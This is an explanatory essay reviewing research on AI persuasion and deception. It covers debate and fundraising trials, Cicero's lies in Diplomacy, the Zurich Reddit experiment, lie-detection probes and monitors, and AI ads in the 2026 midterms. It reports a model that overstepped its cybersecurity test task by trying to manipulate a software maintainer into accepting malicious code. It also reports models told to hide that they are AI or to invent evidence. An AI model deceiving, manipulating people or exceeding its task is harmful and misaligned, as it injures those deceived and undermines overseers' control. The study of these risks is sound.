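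Hölbling and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis of the first comparisons found that AI and humans were roughly equally persuasive, though results varied between studies. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that single messages by GPT-4 rivalled those of human persuasion experts. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64.4% of the pairs that were not tied.

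In a live quiz in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than human persuaders at steering participants towards particular answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Human persuaders in such studies may not try very hard, but these could earn bonuses for succeeding, which were a reason to try hard.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) found that the largest models wrote messages barely more persuasive than those of much smaller models. Someone reading that study alone might have expected AI persuasion to level off near the human level.

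*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with about 42,000 people in Britain. A conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Model size also mattered more in conversation, where each tenfold increase in training computing power added about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different further training.

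The same study found little benefit from tailoring. Giving a model the participant's age, politics, education and reasons for their opinion added less than half a point on average. This seems to conflict with GPT-4's success in the debates, but a persuader in a longer conversation can learn a lot from the replies. The result is evidence against the idea that a short personal profile reveals a hidden weakness, but much weaker evidence about an AI that has read someone's private messages for years.

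*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conversations with AI could sway voters in real elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were closer to ten points. The models relied mostly on facts and evidence, not all of it accurate, and were less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

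Facts had also weakened belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists considered almost immune to them. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then had GPT-4 answer their reasons. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later. The experiment had no human persuaders, so a patient and extremely well-read person might have done equally well. In 2026 Costello and other colleagues found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

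### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

None of this work had tested AI against the best available humans with plenty of time to prepare. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran that test in four experiments with 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The 6,923 people targeted for persuasion did not know whether they were talking to an AI or to one of 295 human persuaders.

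The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to return museum objects to other countries. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. AI led each group of humans by several points:

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None required | 8.2 |
| Selected ordinary people | Had won through a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
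| Elite debaters | Had competed at world championships | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | The same, with feedback and practice against the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations each | 5.9 |

The human persuaders had financial incentives and time to prepare. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and the best could win £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week early. For the coached debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues built a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have said at important moments. The tool reduced the AI's lead by only about half a point.

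These figures suggest that human skill has a fairly small effect in this setting. Champion debaters were about 3.6 points more persuasive than ordinary people, and the AI's lead over the champions was larger than that. Most of the models were out of date by the time the revised paper appeared in November 2026, so newer ones might have a larger lead.

On Linch's scale, this puts AI above some very good humans at typed argument with strangers about public policy, but not above the peak human level in general. Debaters learn to convince trained judges by speaking, and canvassers mostly work face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that someone the listener already knew and trusted might also have done better.

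The chat program may have handicapped the humans too. It blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. A real campaigner could have pasted in prepared answers. These restrictions matter because speed, rather than better judgement, turned out to be central to the AI's advantage.

### Slowing the AI down

In the experiment with the coached debaters, some participants talked to an AI with limits on its messages. The researchers aimed for an average of 51 words a message and a delay of 92 seconds before each one, which matched how the debaters had written. Under these limits, the AI only tied with the debaters.

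The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in a typical conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well the persuader understood them fell by only about seven points, and they found the slower AI more human. Therefore, the unrestricted AI's extra persuasive power seems to have come more from information than from warmth.

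The average number of checkable claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the human and AI groups (R² = 0.89). The count included both true and false claims, and some AI models were more accurate than the humans while others were far less accurate. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans was too small to distinguish from zero.

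Hackenburg and colleagues had already found this pattern in their 2025 experiments. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the instructions and training that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A model pushed to produce many facts apparently runs out of good ones or checks them less carefully.

The slowdown is better evidence than the correlation because people were randomly assigned to the slower AI. But it changed the speed, length and number of claims together, and perhaps long, fluent answers persuade by looking authoritative. The test may also have understated the AI's skill, since the researchers had given the models a strategy that depends on presenting a lot of information. A model that planned for short messages from the start might have beaten the debaters while writing at their pace.

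Adding more claims would eventually stop making the AI more persuasive. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling adds about the same amount. In a 14-minute conversation, 37 claims is one every 23 seconds. Tripling that number would mean one every eight seconds and would add about as much persuasion as going from 12 to 37 did. Most people could not absorb facts at that rate, so a much larger effect from one conversation would have to come from something other than more facts.

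A perfectly rational listener would give less weight to 37 facts if the speaker had picked them all to support one side. The researchers assigned the positions in advance, so the number of supporting facts mostly reflected how hard the persuader had searched for them. Participants seem to have corrected for this only partly, if at all. They had little reason to be suspicious, because the models in the 2025 experiments were told not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone.

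### Signatures and donations

Changing an opinion is easier than getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page. A conversation with the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 points in the second, which used newer models and different instructions.

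The two kinds of success were unrelated. Models and instructions that changed opinions most were no better than others at producing signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies, and the one that relied on facts about the issue was the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective at getting people to sign:

| Instruction to the AI | Increase in signatures (percentage points) |
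|---|---|
| Combine any of the other strategies | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Build up from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The remaining four strategies were appealing to emotion, telling people they are the kind who act on their values, asking them to imagine regretting inaction, and explaining what their action would achieve. All of the strategies come from existing research, and building up from small commitments would also be familiar to an intelligence case officer. The combined strategy did only slightly better than the others. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that getting people into a conversation probably matters more than choosing the right technique.

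Most of the effect on signatures came from people who already supported the cause, while most of the effect on opinions came from people who did not. The AI therefore often got people to act on a sympathy they already had. People with a motive may need little persuasion to act, just as a parent may run into a burning house on being told that their child is inside.

The last of the four contests with experts, unlike the petition experiments, included human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with the fundraising firm AppcoUK, whose canvassers had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus, talked to one of the firm's canvassers or to Claude Opus 4.6, and then decided how much of the bonus to give to the charity. The AI raised 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers, or nearly 15 pence more per person, which made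 it more than three times as effective by this measure.

The researchers had told the AI to explain what donations achieve, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven strategies they were asked about, including emotional appeal and building commitment. The AI may have used these strategies without being told to, or participants may have rated it highly because they liked talking to it.

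It is less clear why the AI won this contest. The large number of facts it gave explains its lead in changing opinions quite well, but facts about an issue were the least effective way to get signatures. The donation experiment did not include a slowed-down AI, so it cannot show how much speed mattered. A reasonable explanation is that the AI used familiar techniques better, which would be some evidence that its advantage came from skill as well as quantity.

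Fifteen pence of unexpected money is also very different from a normal donation. AppcoUK's real donors gave the charity an average of about £36.50 each, without being paid to listen. The experiment shows that the AI was better at making this small request, but not that it would be three times as good at getting a monthly donation, let alone a password.

### How quickly the effect fades

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. In the experiments on policy questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size, usually after about five to ten months. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. The effect on donations was no longer detectable when participants received another £1 to divide. The researchers had registered plans in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up,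 so its results deserve a little less confidence.

The earlier conversational study followed people for one month, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained at the end. If the effect kept fading at that rate, only about 1% would be left after five months. The 15% that remained in the later study suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest, although the two studies are hard to compare because they used different models and issues.

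The conspiracy study is the exception, since its effect had not faded after two months. This may be because GPT-4 answered each person's own reasons for a belief, and people may not easily return to a reason they have seen refuted. By contrast, someone who becomes more favourable to the monarchy after a chat will keep meeting people and reading articles that take the opposite view. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

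How much fading matters depends on the persuader's goal. An AI trying to get voters to support a policy next year would lose most of what it gained from a single conversation. One trying to get a guard to open a door needs the effect to last only a few minutes. An AI could also talk to the same person every week, but researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect, increase it or just bore people.

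### Training models to persuade

The models that beat the debaters were general-purpose systems following instructions. Developers can also train a model specifically to persuade, and the 2025 conversational study tested two ways to do this.

In the first method, imitation, Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This produced no clear gain in persuasiveness.

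The second was selection. The researchers trained a separate model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made the open models about 2.3 points more persuasive. The effect of a small model that could run on a laptop rose from about six points to about nine, making it about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Commercial models, which had already been trained extensively, gained only about 0.6 points.

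Selection of this kind probably offers limited further gains in persuasiveness. If the persuasiveness of possible replies follows a bell curve, even a perfect judge choosing from a million replies instead of 12 would only triple the gain. The system also chooses only among replies the model would have written anyway, so it would rarely find a very strange one.

Reinforcement learning is a more plausible route to unfamiliar methods, because it rewards a model for results and can gradually push it towards behaviour it would never have started with. AlphaGo learned partly this way. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to conversations with simulated people. A reward at the end of a conversation cannot be traced to a particular remark, so the system tracks the simulated listener's beliefs throughout.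 The persuader can then learn which moves helped, even when the listener's opinion moves back and forth. This addresses part of the feedback problem, although anything the model learned from simulated people would still need testing on real ones.

The choice of reward also affects which methods of persuasion a model can discover. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a system rewarded for persuasion, emotion, politeness, coherence and not repeating itself. These are sensible goals for a product, but rewarding politeness and coherence steers a model away from the strange-sounding messages in which a new method might first appear.

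### Would a new method have shown up?

The AI's measured lead comes mainly from quantity and speed, at least for opinions. When held to the debaters' pace, it was about as persuasive as coached champions, which is impressive but not superhuman. It did not clearly change more minds than humans who made the same number of claims, as it should have if it had also been using some powerful unfamiliar method. The measurements are not precise enough to rule out an extra advantage of a point or two.

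People who expect new methods can reply that the experiments gave the AI little chance to use one. In the policy contests, the researchers told every model to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025. The 2025 study instructed models using that strategy to "focus on building a logical case rather than using emotional appeals". The results therefore don't show much about what the models could do with other methods.

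Other experiments gave models more freedom than the contests with experts did. In 2025, models told simply to be as persuasive as possible had an average effect of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for those told to use information. Models allowed to mix several strategies as they liked did not beat those told to use information either. The models chose slightly worse methods for themselves than the researchers had chosen for them.

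In one of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to act as an "unscrupulous canvasser" and invent evidence whenever a lie would work better than the truth. It was not significantly more persuasive than the same model using the ordinary information strategy. Lying may offer little advantage on political questions, where both sides have plenty of real facts to choose from, but it would matter much more to an AI pretending to be someone's employer.

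A stronger version of the reply is that none of these models was searching for new methods of persuasion. Each had a few minutes with a stranger and could not test an odd idea on a thousand people and use the results to improve it. The models had also learned to write from human text and then to behave acceptably, so it would be surprising if they had produced an unknown method on request. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that present models do not use such methods without being trained to, but weak evidence about what a superintelligence could find if it searched.

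Outsiders cannot easily search the conversations for unfamiliar tactics, because Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example transcripts. They kept the rest private under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work. The conversations contain personal details, and anyone who had the transcripts and the results could use them to train a more persuasive model. Those are good reasons for secrecy, but they mean that only the few people with access can look for unexplained successes.

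Researchers could look for such successes without publishing anything by repeating the contest with the slowed-down AI for each new generation of models, holding speed, length and the number of claims at human levels. If AI then began to beat coached champions by a wide margin, the explanation would have to be greater skill or something new, not quantity. People with access to the transcripts could check whether they recognised what the AI was doing.

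## Experiments on AI deception and on catching it

Persuasion trials measure how far people's opinions move on average, so an argument that convinces nine people in ten scores very well. That average would be a poor measure of deception, because a forged letter that fools nine officers still fails if a tenth recognises it and tells the others. A deceiver has to track what the target already knows, keep each new statement consistent with earlier ones, and avoid discovery until the target has acted.

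It can also be hard to tell whether an AI is deceiving anyone, because language models often say false things by mistake. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use the term "strategic deception" for deception that depends on incentives. For example, a chatbot is deceiving strategically if it gives the wrong date for a battle only when this would help it win a game, but if it always gives the wrong date, it is making a mistake.

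*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adds the idea of sustained deception, in which the target's beliefs stay wrong over many steps to the AI system's benefit. Human moles have kept up such deception for years, but most experiments on AI last only minutes. Games are the easiest place to begin because they have clear incentives and a score.

### Bluffing by calculation

A poker player bluffs by betting on a weak hand as if it were strong. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player makes a final bet of $100. Her opponent can fold, or pay $100 to see her cards. If he pays, he wins $200 when she is bluffing and loses $100 when she isn't, so he breaks even on average if one in three of her bets is a bluff. If she bluffed more often, he could profit by always paying, and if she bluffed less often, he could save money by always folding.

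If the pot is *p* and the bet is *b*, the share of her bets that should be bluffs is *b*/(*p* + 2*b*), assuming all her other bets are winning hands. This is a quarter for a $50 bet into a $100 pot and four-ninths for a $400 bet. The strategy works even if her opponent knows these figures, because he still can't tell which bets are bluffs. She leaves him with no good choice, much as the prosecutor in the courtroom example gives the judge just enough evidence to convict.

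Real poker is far too complicated for this kind of formula. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points. Brown and Sandholm (2017) built a program called Libratus that learned by playing against itself, without records of human games. It began by choosing actions at random. After each simulated hand, it calculated how much better or worse it would have done with each alternative, added the result to a running total for that action, and chose actions with higher totals more often.

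Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days. It used their moves to decide which parts of its strategy to fill in. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand.

Pluribus, which followed in 2019, played against five opponents at once. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that before each decision, it worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding. It balanced these choices so that its bets would reveal little, then made the move for its real hand. Against professionals who had each won more than $1 million, it gained about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands. It kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study its habits, but its results stayed fairly steady. Computing its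 basic strategy took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144.

Pluribus also made "donk bets" far more often than professionals do. In a donk bet, a player matches someone's bet in one round and then opens the betting in the next. Most human players avoid this because they consider it weak, as Carnegie Mellon University explained when it announced the result. During training, Pluribus also tried "limping", which means entering a hand by matching the big blind instead of raising, but it mostly gave this up, as experts recommend.

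Darren Elias, one of the professionals the poker AI Pluribus beat, thought its main strength was mixing different plays at random. People try to do this too, he said in remarks quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, but most can't do it consistently.

This is the clearest case of a machine deceiving people in ways that human experts had avoided, although Pluribus found value in a known move, donk betting, rather than inventing a new one. It could learn this by playing against copies of itself because the rules of poker are fixed and a copy is a good enough opponent. That kind of practice isn't possible for other deceptions, such as deceiving a prison guard. Pluribus also used the same strategy against every opponent, so it beat the professionals without learning anything about them.

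An unfamiliar strategy may not keep its advantage. Brown and Sandholm note that AI systems beat top humans at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but that people learned to beat the systems after more experience.

### Lies in Diplomacy and games with secret roles

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and nobody has to keep a promise. In 2022 the technology company Meta announced Cicero, a program that plays the game. Its planning system predicted what everyone would do and chose Cicero's moves, and its language model wrote messages to match. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once.

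Peter Park and colleagues found several lies in Cicero's transcripts the year after Meta said it had made Cicero largely honest. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany on an attack in the North Sea, promised England that it would defend the area, and then told Germany that England believed the promise. On another occasion, it went offline and later said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

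One of Cicero's developers had said that it never backstabbed anyone intentionally but sometimes changed its mind. This is conceivable, because Cicero only had to match each message to its plan at that moment. But it is hard to believe in the North Sea case, because Cicero made its promise to England after agreeing on the attack with Germany. Whatever was happening inside the program, England had a false belief that Cicero stood to gain from.

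Any experienced Diplomacy player would recognise this trick, and a top-10% ranking is some way below the best human players. Cicero is therefore evidence that an AI can deceive people competently using known methods, even when its developers have tried to prevent it.

Newer systems may be much better. In a December 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen described experiments by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which 16,000 people played games involving deception and secret information. Players who had such information had an incentive not to reveal it if their partner was an AI, but Gausen said that AI systems were "superhuman" at getting it out of them.

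This is the most direct claim that AI already exceeds humans at a form of deception, but the talk included no scores or information about the human players' skill. Getting someone to reveal a secret is in some ways easier than making them believe a detailed false story, because the deceiver can succeed by asking the right questions.

Other studies have language models play against each other. *Multicultural Spyfall* (2026) uses a game in which everyone except a spy knows a secret location, and the spy tries to work it out from the conversation without getting caught. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. Most of the spy's losses came from guessing the wrong location, which suggests that the models had more trouble interpreting what others said than hiding their own role. These results don't show how the models compare with people.

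### Passing as human

To pose as someone's colleague, an AI first has to seem human. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a recent version by Jones and Bergen, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular persona. Interrogators should choose a perfect imitation only half the time, so they found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the real people.

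This is superhuman in a narrow sense. The AI beat ordinary participants in short conversations, and people rarely have to practise seeming human.

Imitating a particular person is harder. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages. The author's friends and colleagues then chatted with two partners and had to say which was the author. They chose the chatbot in 7 of 10 rounds when the other partner was a friend imitating the author. When the other partner was the real author, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds.

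Neither result means much yet. Ten coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to three about a third of the time. The players also had to discuss set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask what they had given the author for a birthday. Outside the game, that would be an obvious question to ask a suspicious caller, though it would be less useful against an AI that had read the author's thank-you messages.

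Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a study in which imitations of a volunteer were much better at fooling strangers than people who knew the volunteer. Someone's close friends may therefore be harder to fool than their bank.

People who want to know whether they are talking to an AI often don't ask directly. *RealityTest* (2026) put 784 people in imaginary situations, such as dealing with customer service or a possible scammer, and asked what they would say to find out. 31% of their replies asked directly. Participants were least likely to ask directly in situations involving deception, and those imagining a conversation on a dating site may have worried about offending a real match.

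Asking a model directly whether it is an AI doesn't always work either. In text conversations, the 17 models in the study admitted it between 8% and 92% of the time. When the researchers instructed the best-performing models not to reveal it, the rate fell to between 3% and 27%. These figures measure how models tend to behave rather than how well they can deceive, but they show that a model's honesty about itself depends heavily on its instructions. Phone calls are not much safer. *RealityTest* cites research in which listeners recognised AI-generated speech only 60% of the time.

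### A software maintainer and an internet forum

AI deception also occurs outside games that people have agreed to play. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which summarises two years of studies with more than 80,000 participants, says that people working for governments have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. It also describes a model that went beyond its task while AISI was testing it on a cybersecurity challenge. The model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, using social engineering (psychological tricks to get someone to weaken security).

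AISI ran its cybersecurity test with open internet access and some of the models' safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 attempts at the challenge. AISI detected unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

The case is mainly evidence of the model's disposition. Nobody had told it to manipulate anyone, but it tried to manipulate a person as another way of solving a technical problem. The case is much weaker evidence of exceptional skill, because criminals have tried to trick software maintainers before, and one attempt is little guide to how often a model would succeed.

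In an experiment that became public in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI models post under false identities on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The people the models argued with did not know that they were talking to an AI or taking part in an experiment.

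According to Linch, the AI ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments by GPT-4o, one of the same models, against arguments from the forum, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile. The live test on the forum may have given a higher figure because the AI could lie about itself, because it was replying to people who wanted to hear the other side, or because the two tests measured different things.

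The Zurich test was unethical because the researchers experimented on people without their consent. Someone who had been assaulted might have confided in an account whose own story of assault was made up. After protests, the researchers abandoned their plans to publish.

The method also had serious faults. The researchers did not randomly assign forum members to an AI or a human, so the two may have replied to different kinds of people. Many human users were presumably commenting casually, while the AI accounts existed only to change minds. A reply wins on the forum when someone says it changed their view, but that change may not last. The percentile also doesn't show how much of the success came from lies and how much from good arguments.

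Linch nevertheless thinks the lack of ethical limits made the test more realistic, because an AI trying to do harm would not respect them either. That seems fair. An invented life story is hard to check in an anonymous forum and seems rude to question. But it is a very old trick, so the test is better evidence that AI can use it easily than that AI can deceive people in some new way.

### How well people detect lies

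People are poor at telling lies from truth by watching or listening to a speaker. The standard estimate is that they are right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It comes from a 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, which combined the results of about 24,000 people judging others' statements. They accepted 61% of the true statements but caught only 47% of the lies.

These judges mostly saw strangers and had no other information. In ordinary life people can check records, as the investigators who caught Ames and Montes did, or wait for the truth to come out. The figure therefore shows how little people's impressions of a speaker protect them from lies, not how many lies succeed in the end.

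It also means an AI has little room to improve on human liars in this kind of test. A perfectly convincing liar would only reduce the judges' accuracy from 54% to about 50%. To reduce it further, the liar would have to seem more honest than people telling the truth.

*RogueAI* (2026) describes a game that could test how well AI can deceive people. A person talks to two AI agents, one of which has been instructed to deceive, and has to identify the deceiver. If people picked the wrong agent more than half the time, the deceiver would seem more honest than the other agent. Since both agents are AI systems, the game cannot show whether a skilled human liar would do equally well.

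In many studies, software that analyses the wording of statements detects lies better than human judges, but it may not help much against an AI. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and a language model reworded statements to try to mislead such software. The model was better than people at making lies look true, and it needed fewer attempts. It was no better at making true statements look like lies once the researchers accounted for the number of attempts. These results are a reason to worry about relying on such software to screen messages, though misleading a program is different from misleading a person.

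### Reading a model's internal activity

The people who run a deceptive AI can examine it in ways that are impossible with a human spy. The CIA could not look at what Ames was thinking, and the lie detector tests he passed record things like pulse and sweating, which show at most that someone is nervous. A language model's "thinking" consists of calculations on a computer, and whoever runs it can record every number. They can also repeat a conversation exactly, or change one fact and see how the model responds.

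The numbers that make up a model's internal activity are hard to interpret. One approach is to train a probe, a small program that learns to distinguish the activity when the model is lying from the activity when it is honest. Training a probe requires examples in which researchers are sure the model is lying. A false answer is not enough, because it may be an honest mistake.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that many of the models researchers had trained for lie-detection tests did not clearly believe the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could confirm from the models' written reasoning. They tried four lie detectors: two probes, a method based on the probabilities a model gives to its possible words, and another AI that read the written reasoning.

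When the researchers told ordinary models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. This is encouraging, because more capable models could have been harder to catch lying. But on the 13 specially trained models, every detector except the one that read the models' reasoning was much less accurate.

That detector had a balanced accuracy of 82%, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers. This is well above Bond and DePaulo's 54%, which is roughly the same kind of average, but the two figures come from very different lies. The researchers had also chosen models whose beliefs showed in their written reasoning, which made the task easier for a detector that reads that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

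AI companies have started to use related tools anyway. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's researchers have found it difficult to fully explain how a model works, but are making progress in translating its internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its deployed models, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

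It is unclear whether these tools would work on a superintelligence. Its concepts might have no good translation into human language, just as eleventh-century languages had no words for the parts of an air conditioner. But a monitor would not need to understand a whole plan to detect that a model was saying something it did not believe.

Also, only people with access to the computer running the AI have the advantage. AISI could stop its agents because they were running on its own systems. The software maintainer saw only the messages and had to judge them like messages from a human stranger.

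## Scale, trust and the gap between the laboratory and the world

AI systems like those that beat champion debaters in experiments are available to almost anyone, and political campaigns, advertisers and foreign governments all have strong reasons to use them. In October 2026 Elon Musk predicted that very persuasive superintelligences would win over a great many people, possibly including him. Yet it is hard to name an election or public debate that AI persuasion has clearly changed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes that AI's success in studies has not carried over to the real world.

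The gap could mean that AI is less persuasive than the experiments suggest. It could also mean that persuasive skill matters less than other things, such as getting people to listen at all. A superintelligence would have more skill, but people might not be any more willing to listen to it.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli's main evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. About 90% of the money came from Republicans, who then lost badly. Tadepalli links the spending figure to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), while Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, credits it to Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute. Deck adds that it is more than 3,000 times the amount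 spent for the 2024 elections. But the Wesleyan Media Project put all advertising for the 2026 elections at over $7 billion by late October, so AI advertisements made up less than 3% of the total.

These advertisements are a poor test of what the experiments measured. Like ordinary advertisements, videos made with AI cannot answer a viewer's objections, and ordinary political advertisements have very small effects. The AI versions may even be worse. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that consumers were more likely to prefer advertisements made by people.

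Deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or recordings of a real person) did not obviously work either. James Talarico won his Senate race in Texas, although he was one of the candidates whom opponents most often imitated in deepfakes. Republican strategists said afterwards that campaigns were still learning how to use AI (Javaid 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). According to Javaid's radio report, *Postmortem of AI ads*, the data that companies gathered this time will probably help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. Such targeting may not help much, since giving an AI a short profile of its listener made little difference in the largest trials.

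Tadepalli also argues that if the AI advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This makes a large late effect unlikely, but it is weak evidence against a small one. If AI advertisements had gained Republicans one point while other causes cost them five, the polls would have been wrong by the same amount. Republicans were also being outspent on ordinary advertising in some states. In Georgia, 93% of the spending on Senate advertisements in the middle two weeks of October favoured the Democrats.

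### Who replies to a chatbot

Chatbots that text voters are much closer to the experiments because they hold conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns load a language model with approved material and let it hold thousands of conversations a day. One candidate who used such a chatbot described himself as "personally pretty against AI." Tadepalli reports in the article that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed for an hour or more.

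A reply rate of 1.7% seems to be normal for political texts. Wisconsin Public Radio reported on a chatbot that supported a candidate in a state court election, CMOtech on a campaign in Washington, and NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* on a firm called Vector Political. Their figures come from the organisations that ran the chatbots:

| Sender | Texts or recipients | Response |
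|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | Over 1.1 million voters | Over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9% |
| Campaign in Washington | Nearly 71,000 texts | 2% replied |
| Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1% |

Vector Political also says that 5 to 10% of people respond to its texts. The two figures may measure different things, since one voter can receive several texts and a reply such as "stop" is hardly a conversation.

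A Republican strategist told NPR that a human almost always writes the first text and the AI takes over only if somebody replies. The low reply rate is therefore almost no evidence of how persuasive the AI is, but it limits what a persuasive AI can achieve. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% reply. If the chatbot changes the vote of one in 25 of those, the campaign gains 680 votes. A chatbot that convinced everyone who replied would gain 17,000. The original chatbot would gain 20,000 if half the voters replied.

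### Foreign influence operations

Foreign governments don't seem to have done any better than most campaigns, though they have fewer scruples. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report, from 2024, on covert operations that had used its models. It rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, a one-to-six measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, and none scored above two. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

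These operations took place well before the systems that beat the debaters existed. OpenAI could also describe only the operations it had discovered, and it might have missed the best ones. But an operation that had changed the minds of millions of people would be difficult to hide completely, so the absence of any known example since then is some evidence that none has happened.

A fake account with no followers has the same problem as the campaign texts. PolitiFact noted after the 2024 American election that prominent people could spread false claims without AI because they already had an audience. Donald Trump repeatedly said that immigrants were coming to the United States illegally to vote, and by October more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting.

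### How much to discount the experiments

Linch rates AI below the median professional at real-world persuasion, but thinks most researchers who study AI persuasion would rate it higher. Linch gives more weight to a general impression of AI's effects than to the experiments. That impression is based partly on how people use AI at work. Software engineers adopted it very quickly once it could do much of their work, but as far as Linch can tell, people in industries that depend on persuasion use it about as much as other office workers do. If AI were clearly better than professionals at most persuasion work, sales and marketing firms would have a strong incentive to use it more. This is reasonable evidence, although some firms may hold back because customers dislike talking to machines.

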